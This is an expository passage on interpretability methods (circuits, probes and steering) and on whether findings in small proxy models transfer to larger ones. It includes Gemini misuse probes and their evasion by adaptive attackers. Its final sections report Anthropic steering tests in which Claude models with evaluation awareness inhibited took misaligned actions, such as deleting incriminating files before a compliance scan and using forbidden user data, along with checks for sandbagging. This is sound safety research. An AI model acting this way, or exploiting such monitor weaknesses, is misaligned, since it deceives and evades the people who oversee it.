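Three standard techniques worked at Chinchilla's scale. The first, logit attribution, measures how much each component's output adds directly to the score of the correct letter. It showed that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Second, the researchers sorted the heads into rough groups by looking at where they attend. Third, they used patching. When they took the outputs of all 45 components from one question and inserted them while the model read another, the model mostly gave the first question's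 answer. The questions came from six subjects that Chinchilla was good at, so the circuit may be tidier than the one it uses for harder questions.

The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, to the letter beside the correct option and raise its score. They depend on earlier heads that collect information from the text of the correct option. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. If C is correct, the query would amount to "the third option", and the key at the letter C would match it.

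Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on the standard questions. The keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions were enough partly because the test used only four letters. Any four points fit into three dimensions once you subtract their average, so a head that only has to tell four letters apart needs no more than that.

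The researchers suspected that the three dimensions represented position in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between options made no real difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the options were labelled 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute.

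With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. The heads therefore seem to combine a general signal for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. One possible reason is that Chinchilla saw lists labelled A to D far more often in training than lists labelled O, E, B and P. Testing only ordinary exam questions would have made "position in a list" look like a complete explanation.

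Other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when Lieberum and colleagues patched them individually. On questions where B was correct, patching almost any of the 45 components lowered the right answer's score. The researchers suspected backup components but did not test for them.

Mueller and colleagues later returned to the question in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, newer models that are much smaller than Chinchilla but can answer multiple-choice questions. They proposed that a model first works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. To separate these steps, they paired questions that differed in both the position of the answer and the letters labelling the options. Suppose the correct option is second in the first question and fourth in the other. Copying only the position from the other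 question into the first should make the model answer with the first question's fourth letter. On easy science questions, this prediction was right 88% of the time at the best layer in Gemma and 84% in Llama.

This is better support for a general position signal than the Chinchilla results, and the randomised letters were part of the design from the start. However, the method behind these figures searches for the directions that best fit the proposed explanation, and the researchers left out questions that the models got wrong. Lieberum and colleagues looked for the signal only in particular heads, so Chinchilla might have a similar one elsewhere in its residual stream.

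### Does attention type matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale*, from May 2026, argues that how spread out a circuit is depends more on the type of attention than on the model's size. Many researchers expect circuits to become more spread out, and so harder to study, as models grow. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where heads share keys and values. The tasks were choosing the right name, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each model, the study removed heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many removals did 80% of the possible damage.

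| Model | Name task | Repeated sequence | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not continue repeated sequences in the first place, so its figure for that task means little. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table lists one removal for factual recall, but the text describes eight.

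Within each family, model size had no consistent effect on the number of removals needed to break a task. Qwen's counts hardly changed over a 14-fold range of sizes, and Pythia's rose on one task and fell on another. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that larger models always have more diffuse circuits. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the growth that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia, because they counted the components needed to keep a task working.

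The claim about attention type is much weaker, because it rests on a comparison of only two model families. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, their training methods and how they split text into tokens. The study acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without shared keys and values, could isolate the cause. It also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

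The counts for Qwen and Pythia can't be compared directly, because removing one set of shared values in Qwen disables every head in the group, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. Counted in individual heads, the name task took six or seven in Qwen and two to five in Pythia, which reverses the result. On repeated sequences, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only factual recall still shows a large difference.

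Even there, the result depends on the choice of facts. The table uses facts that every model in a family could recall. When the study tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts that it could recall itself, the number of removals fell from 93 to 4. That drop is far larger than the remaining gap between 4 removals in Pythia and 1 in Qwen.

The heads found in Qwen may also not be specific to these tasks. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the decisive heads for both names and facts were in the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so setting part of it to zero could disrupt almost anything the model does. As a control, the study removed a random head from the middle of the network and found no damage. This shows that the first layer matters more than a typical middle layer, but not that the removed heads do anything specific to names or facts.

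A better control is to remove the circuit for a different task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) did this for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit hurt performance more than removing random components, so the circuits passed the usual test. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers.

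Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied so much between examples that only about 4% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the set that recurred across the task. Li and Subramani also found that the two methods often identified different components as the circuit for the same task.

To test the claim about attention type convincingly, researchers would need to train the same model twice on the same data, once with shared keys and values and once without. They would count individual heads, patch in values from matched corrupted prompts instead of zeros, and check that each removal does not harm performance on unrelated tasks. Without such a test, a researcher about to search a 70B model has good reason to note its attention type, but not much basis for expecting a single head to account for the circuit.

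## What does a probe trained in the target confirm?

Searching a large model for a circuit can take thousands of patching runs, but training a probe takes only some labelled texts and the activations the model computes as it processes them. A probe is therefore often the easiest way to test a proxy finding in the target. If a probe in a small model can tell requests for medical advice from small talk, we would predict that a probe trained in the target on similar texts can too. The new probe learns its own weights, so only the idea of what to look for, and perhaps how deep in the network to look, carries over from the proxy.

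### How to score a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over the text:

$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the vector of activations at token *j*. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until texts with the property score high and other texts score low. The probe flags a text if its score *s* is above a chosen threshold.

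A probe's false positive rate is how often it flags texts that lack the property, and its false negative rate is how often it misses texts that have it. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

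Suppose two complaints score 3 and 1, and two thank-you notes score 2 and 0. The complaint scores higher in three of the four complaint-note pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags one thank-you note and misses one complaint, so both error rates are 50%. If every score rises by 2, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the probe flags all four texts at the same threshold.

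Something similar happens when developers update a model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

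In the nine comparisons from the study's first phase, using stored harmless prompts to choose a new threshold returned the false positive rate to its intended level. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a monitor of this kind depends on the geometry of a specific checkpoint, so other updates may do damage that a new threshold can't repair. A successful probe therefore confirms something about one version of the target, and researchers have to recheck the probe after each update.

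### Information the model may not use

A probe can pick up on the wrong information, as well as information that the model never uses. Training can fit the probe to any combination of activations that correlates with the labels, and the labels may correlate with something other than the property of interest. If every complaint in the training set is long and every thank-you note is short, a probe could score perfectly by measuring length.

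Testing the probe on texts from a different source can catch such shortcuts. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on texts written by GPT-4o to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. On six datasets from other sources, most of them real conversations, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. The probe had still learned some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency".

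Another check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels, as in the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reflects its own capacity to memorise and is weak evidence about the model. When a probe has no trained weights and is just the difference between two average activations, researchers can also try directions that contain no information about the property.

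Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran both controls on probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Several studies had scored such probes on the same 400 prompts. Half are synthetic multiple-choice questions labeled "testing", and half are real user requests labeled "deployment". The two halves look so different that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score.

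The most direct way to address this problem is to vary the format and the property separately. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and casual user messages as examples of deployment. Another model then rewrote user messages in the format of benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation, but none of a set of casually worded evaluation prompts. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

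Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages as evaluation and recognised all of the casual evaluation prompts. This is an improvement, but the second probe may still not detect evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset instead. The first probe was also arguably right about the rewritten messages, since a person who saw a user's question rewritten with four lettered options might well take it for a test.

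Even a probe that passes all these checks may be only weakly related to the model's responses. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, their probes separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The researchers then gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and had a judge model rate how much awareness of being tested each response showed. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's rating was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

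The correlation is low partly because the models rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a rating of zero, which left very little variation for any probe to predict. When Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of some of these models, the ratings rose, so a direction can have an effect even when the correlation is weak.

### Detecting misuse in Gemini

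For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks only needs a probe that reliably recognises them, and a probe costs far less to run than a second language model that reads every request.

Attacks are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had an excellent AUROC, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. If a probe with those error rates monitored a million requests, 100 of them attacks, it would catch 43 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that probes would work better as a first filter, with a language model checking the uncertain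 cases.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this approach on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the company's production models. They trained probes on a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they resemble the everyday questions of programmers and security professionals. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short examples and tested them on several kinds of input, including very long ones. To make the long inputs, they placed a short request before, after or among the contents of software repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

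| Probe design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, softmax weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, because it averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but −0.999 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

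An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each token's activations through a small network, which gives a vector *y<sub>j</sub>*, and then computes a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

The learned vector *v* determines each token's score, and *q* determines its weight. The full probe adds up several such averages. The weights are computed with softmax, so they are never zero, and a very large number of unimportant tokens can outweigh a few important ones. In the example above, suppose the probe gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 200-token prompt, the harmful tokens have 99.8% of the total weight and the score is close to 5. In the 900,000-token prompt, they have about 4% of the weight, and the score falls to −0.74. A probe trained only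 on short texts never has to learn a weight ratio larger than 400 to 1.

The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs and missed 87.9% of the attacks. It therefore triggered too rarely, although Kramár and colleagues describe the softmax weighting as "overtriggering" on long inputs.

The first replacement, MultiMax, has several scoring vectors. For each vector, it takes the highest score any token gets, then adds up those scores. Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, so this probe missed almost no long attacks. But every extra token is another chance for harmless text to score high, which probably explains why the probe flagged 7.8% of the harmless long inputs. A version with twice as many scoring vectors flagged 82% of them.

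The researchers chose a compromise design for further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. A harmful request fills several windows however long the rest of the prompt is, while a single odd token is usually averaged with nine ordinary ones. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites and improves programs, to search for better probes, it produced similar designs.

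When trained on long inputs, the original attention probe also handled them well, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The information was therefore readable in the target all along, and the first result would have been misleading evidence about what Gemini represents.

The figures for the linear probe probably understate what such a probe can do. When Kramár and colleagues trained their linear probe on a smaller open model, Gemma-2 9B, its median AUROC across standard classification tasks was 0.81. A logistic regression from earlier work, also a linear probe, reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to a training setup designed for larger probes. Poor training could explain some of the missed short attacks, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 13.7% to 99.1%.

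The same experiments on Gemma show what can go wrong with a proxy. The ordinary attention probe tied for the best median AUROC, at 0.975, and probes that used MultiMax scored slightly lower, at 0.969. A researcher who chose a design on those results could easily have picked the attention probe, which missed most of the long attacks in Gemini. The Gemma tasks could not reveal this problem because they involved no shift from short to long inputs, so the difference between the models may have mattered little.

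Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with language models prompted to classify the same inputs, using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.0%, and the cheaper Flash Lite scored 3.7%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

They then combined the probe and the language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends all other inputs to the language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars overlap, so this ranking is uncertain, but the cascade clearly costs much less than Flash alone for similar accuracy.

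A cascade works best when its two parts make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4, the errors of a linear probe and a separate text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but this is less of a problem for a first filter than for a system that blocks users.

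Google later deployed misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment. The error rates above come from test sets rather than live traffic, and whether they are low enough depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The probes also remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers, who adjust their requests to get past a defence. The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of these attacks, and Kramár and colleagues cite work arguing that preventing them may be impossible. They present probes as an addition to other safeguards, such as measures aimed at individual users.

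### The same probe, different clues

A probe may work in both the proxy and the target but detect different things in each. In the case of evaluation awareness, for example, a model could recognise a test by its layout or by working out what the question is for.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) compared six open models from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 400 prompts and asked it whether each prompt came from a test or real use, and why. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the reasons into categories. The table lists the models in order of size, with the percentage of responses in each of the four main categories and in the first two combined.

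| Model | Layout | Artificial content | First two combined | Purpose of the prompt | Known benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5 | 52.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5 | 51.5 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 30.5 | 39.0 | 69.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5 | 32.5 | 66.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0 | 32.0 | 60.0 | 19.5 | 17.5 |

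Singh and Chaudhary count layout and artificial content together as reasons about format. On that definition, format accounted for 90% to 96% of the reasons in models below 5 billion parameters and 60% to 66% in the two largest. But "artificial content" covers things like placeholder names and oversimplified code, which are arguably part of what a prompt says rather than how it looks. Layout fell only from an average of 39% in the three smallest models to 31% in the two largest. Most of the drop came from artificial content, which fell from 54% to 32%.

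These figures describe the reasons the models gave, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. A larger model might respond to the same lettered options as a small one but be better at giving a sophisticated explanation. The instructions also asked for "specific structural or semantic evidence", which invites comments about layout. Because the question raised the possibility of a test, the results don't show that any of these models would notice one unprompted.

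Singh and Chaudhary have some evidence that doesn't depend on stated reasons. In the two Phi-3 models, they estimated how much each token of a prompt contributed to the choice between "evaluation" and "deployment". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This fits the idea that the smaller model relies on a few telltale markers, but the comparison covers only two models.

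Their probes can't settle the question. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.61 in the smallest model to 0.79 in Gemma 3 12B, and most layers were near 0.5. Picking the best of dozens of layers after seeing the scores also makes a probe look better than it is. Even accurate probes would not have shown which clues their scores depended on. Someone who rules out a layout shortcut in a 1B proxy therefore has to rule it out again in the target.

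*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives reason to doubt that larger models have stopped relying on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues asked 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the prompts that Devbunova had built to separate format from purpose, the best score was only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so both had been relying largely on format. Size made little difference overall, adding about 0.07 to AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

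Nayan and colleagues also trained probes, mainly in two small Gemma 3 models. The probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The models may represent the difference between tests and real use but fail to act on it. Or the probes may have detected surface features that survived the rewriting, as the results from Devbunova's first probe would suggest.

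In either case, a probe's score is a poor guide to how well a model can recognise a test, and that ability is a poor guide to the model's other behaviour. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of evaluation awareness across models and found only one statistically significant correlation out of 15, between a model's ability to detect tests and its resistance to changes in how a harmful request is framed. Testing more models might show that some of the other correlations are real, but for now a result on one measure doesn't justify a prediction about another.

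Probe scores are also hard to compare between a proxy and a target because they depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. Noël built probes from 36 combinations of phrases that present the same task either as a test or as real use. In four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one combination gave a correlation of +0.94 between model size and probe score, which would suggest that larger models are more aware of being tested, but another gave −0.82. Overall, 21 combinations gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

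Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance in the choice of test items doesn't explain the result, because each combination gave much the same trend on separate halves of the items. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families. Two published studies disagreed about whether larger models have higher scores, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

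Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between the models. Much of the rest arose because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël estimated how reliably the scores would rank the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability would reach only 0.02 with one wording and unlimited test items, but 0.54 with unlimited wordings and the original number of items. To claim that a target represents something more strongly than its proxy does, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison with many wordings, and even then the ranking might not be dependable.

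## What does steering the target confirm?

A probe can detect information in the target model but doesn't show whether the model uses it, so the next step is to intervene. Patching works well for single answers, such as the name of a city. Steering works better for broad tendencies, such as caution or flattery, because a researcher can shift the model's activations while it writes a long response or carries out a task.

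If weakening a direction for "this is a test" makes a small open model behave worse, then weakening such a direction in the target should make the target behave worse too, if the finding carries over. Anthropic has run experiments like this on several of its production models, and the size of the effect has varied across models.

### Making and applying a steering vector

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's report on its tests of that model, describes a simple way to make a steering vector:

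1. Write two prompts that differ in one concept, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
2. Run the target on both prompts and record its activations at the last token of each, at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. Most of what the prompts share, such as their grammar, cancels out. The difference is the steering vector.
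4. Run the target on new text. Add the vector at that layer to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to inhibit the concept.

The researcher also has to choose a strength. One common way to set it is relative to the size of the activations already there:

$$h_j' = h_j - s\,N\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *h<sub>j</sub>* is the activation at token *j*, *v* is the steering vector, ‖*v*‖ is its length, *N* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and *s* is the strength. Suppose the two prompts give activations of (5, 1, 6) and (2, 1, 2). The steering vector is their difference, (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. If the average activation has length 8 and the strength is 0.25, the researcher scales the steering vector to length 0.25 × 8 = 2 and subtracts the result, (1.2, 0, 1.6), from the activation at every token. Real activations have thousands of numbers instead of three.

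Activations differ in size between layers and between models, so a steering vector of length 2 might be large compared with a proxy's activations and negligible compared with the target's. Steering strength is easier to compare when it is measured relative to activation size, although two models can still respond very differently to the same relative strength.

The word "inhibit" can be misleading, because steering against a concept can push the model towards the opposite concept as well as weaken the original one. The formula subtracts the same amount at every token, so tokens that had nothing to do with fiction shift towards "real".

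An SAE trained on the target is another source of directions. The researcher picks features that seem relevant by looking at the texts that activate them.

### How a steering result can mislead

If the steering is too weak, the behaviour being studied won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the concept doesn't affect it. To guard against this, the researcher can also measure something the vector should change directly. For a vector about being tested, that could be how often the model mentions a test. If the model mentions tests less often but the behaviour stays the same, that is stronger evidence that the concept doesn't affect the behaviour.

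Steering too strongly degrades the model's output. Garbled text is obvious, but milder damage is harder to spot because it can look like a change in the model's values. For example, the model might still write fluently but skip the step in which it would have found a reason to refuse. Checking its accuracy on unrelated questions at the same steering strength would help detect such damage.

Researchers usually find a workable steering strength by trial and error. Anthropic tuned its strengths for Sonnet 4.5 by hand, looking for the largest visible effects that did not seriously degrade the output, and used a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts. This approach is reasonable for exploring a model, but it tends to exaggerate an effect if researchers measure it on the same scenarios they used for tuning.

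A vector can also combine two concepts. Suppose a researcher contrasts prompts about supervised work with prompts about unsupervised work, and the supervised ones happen to be more formal. Subtracting the resulting vector would weaken the model's representation of being supervised and also make it more casual, and either change could affect how readily it agrees to a request. Agarwal and colleagues resolved a similar ambiguity in the "minus" direction from the study of arithmetic sign errors by steering solutions that were already correct.

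Finally, almost any disturbance might produce the effect, so researchers repeat the experiment with unrelated directions of the same length. A vector of random numbers is a lenient control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses. Random SAE features are usually stricter, since the model's activations do vary along them. Neither control can detect bundling, because a vector that mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically" would still have a larger effect than an unrelated one.

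### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests but often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The researchers assembled 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Four came from contrasting prompts about fiction, hypothetical situations and testing. The other ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

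The main experiment used 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a chance to do something wrong in its own interest. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was being tested in over 80% of them and took no misaligned actions. Inhibiting any of the vectors made such statements significantly less common. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of scenarios, but most vectors led to misaligned actions in 1% to 5% of scenarios or in none.

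As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random SAE features, using the same vector length as for the chosen features. This reduced stated awareness less than inhibiting the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

The results were weaker on two other sets of scenarios, one about sabotaging research and one about financial crime.

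| Test | Stated awareness, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 scenarios) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic emphasises that the steered model never did worse than Sonnet 4 in these tests. But on the honeypots, the most effective vector undid most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, the improvement was much larger and steering undid only a small part of it. Recognising tests may therefore explain much of the progress on the honeypots but little of it on research sabotage, unless the steering left much of that recognition in place.

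The random features make it unlikely that mere disturbance explains the honeypot results, though not as unlikely as "zero under ten random features" might suggest. If the 14 chosen vectors were no different from random ones, the largest effect among all 24 would still come from a chosen vector 58% of the time. It is stronger evidence that several chosen vectors had an effect and no random one did. If half of the 14 had an effect, for instance, chance alone would put all seven among the chosen vectors only about 1% of the time.

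The random features were not a matched control for the vectors from contrasting prompts. Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the chosen SAE features, but scaled the vectors from contrasting prompts by multiplying each raw difference by a constant, so their lengths varied.

One transcript shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant at a company, and a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct. The model normally refuses to delete the incriminating files. When the researchers inhibited a vector contrasting "undergoing testing" with "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted them. The unsteered response had not mentioned a test, so the model may have recognised one without saying so. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for misaligned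 responses. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

Impaired reasoning doesn't explain every case. In another scenario, the model could improve its results by training on user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, it used the data and stated that doing so broke the policy, so it evidently still understood the rule.

That example comes from a second experiment, in which another model played the part of users and tools over many turns and Anthropic scored the conversations. The researchers used 50 scenarios and a lower steering strength, because longer conversations broke down more easily. Several vectors increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In these cases the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it showed no sign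 of pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Bundling is harder to rule out than disturbance. Anthropic considers it unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. But training can link two concepts even if those prompts never mention them together. Anthropic later disclosed that Sonnet 4.5's training had included prompts resembling honeypots. If the model learned to refuse whenever a scenario looked staged, a direction for "staged" could also encode refusal, whatever prompts the researchers used to find it.

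A steering effect also doesn't show how much a direction matters when nobody is steering. To examine that, the researchers sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier snapshot of the model and checked whether the activity of four relevant features predicted its behaviour. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They may affect ordinary behaviour somewhat, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

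The earlier snapshot also responded more strongly to steering. Almost every vector eliminated its statements about being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Steering effects thus differed noticeably between two snapshots from a single training run, so the size of an effect in one model may not reliably predict its size in another.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says the company removed some training material it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, and never trained this model on honeypot-like prompts. The finished model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

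This time the researchers took all the vectors from the residual stream at the middle layer and applied them at 0.25 times the average length of the activations there. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise strange output was still negligible. The vectors again came from contrasting prompts and SAE features, with random SAE features as a control.

In simulated conversations, inhibiting the chosen vectors usually reduced stated awareness and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. But steering with random features did the same to a lesser degree, so at least part of the effect came from disturbing the model in general. The steered model was somewhat more likely to do the mildly concerning things it already did without steering, but it did nothing new or extreme.

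Steering had no effect in the scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime. In a third set, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, some of the chosen vectors slightly increased misaligned actions and the random features did not. This result most resembles the one from the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, but the effect is much smaller.

Two further tests measured whether the model would help deceive a user and whether it would flatter users who held impossible beliefs. Several vectors made the scores worse, others made them better, and random features sometimes changed them by as much. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness is unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. But the model hardly ever mentioned being tested in them, so the researchers couldn't check that the steering had worked by looking for a drop in such remarks. The conclusion rests on the assumption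 that vectors which suppressed awareness elsewhere also suppressed it here.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.5 was deliberately underperforming on questions about laboratory biology. Inhibiting evaluation awareness, or a separate direction for refusing requests, did not significantly change its scores. This is only mild evidence against deliberate underperformance, because a vector that missed the relevant direction would have given the same result.

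### What the second experiment does to the first

The Opus 4.5 results don't overturn the honeypot results for Sonnet 4.5, where random features had no effect on misaligned actions, but they do show that the effect of steering on behaviour varies between Claude models. Someone using Sonnet 4.5 as a proxy for Opus 4.5 would have correctly predicted that steering reduces stated awareness, but would probably have overestimated how much it worsens behaviour. The two models came from the same company within two months of each other, and are much closer to each other than either is to an open 8-billion-parameter model.

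The second experiment also shows that each test needs its own control. Random features did not change Sonnet 4.5's actions in the honeypots, but in Opus 4.5 they sometimes changed scores as much as the chosen vectors did. A researcher who skipped the random features in Opus 4.5 because they had changed nothing in Sonnet 4.5 would have attributed too much of the effect to evaluation awareness.

It is uncertain why the effect shrank. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness is less salient to Opus 4.5, but notes that the vectors and tests differed too much for a direct comparison. Tim Hua, a researcher who has run similar experiments on open models, guesses in his informal posts, *Tim Hua's Shortform*, that the new training helped. In his view, Opus 4.5 relies less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well, so removing that thought changes little.

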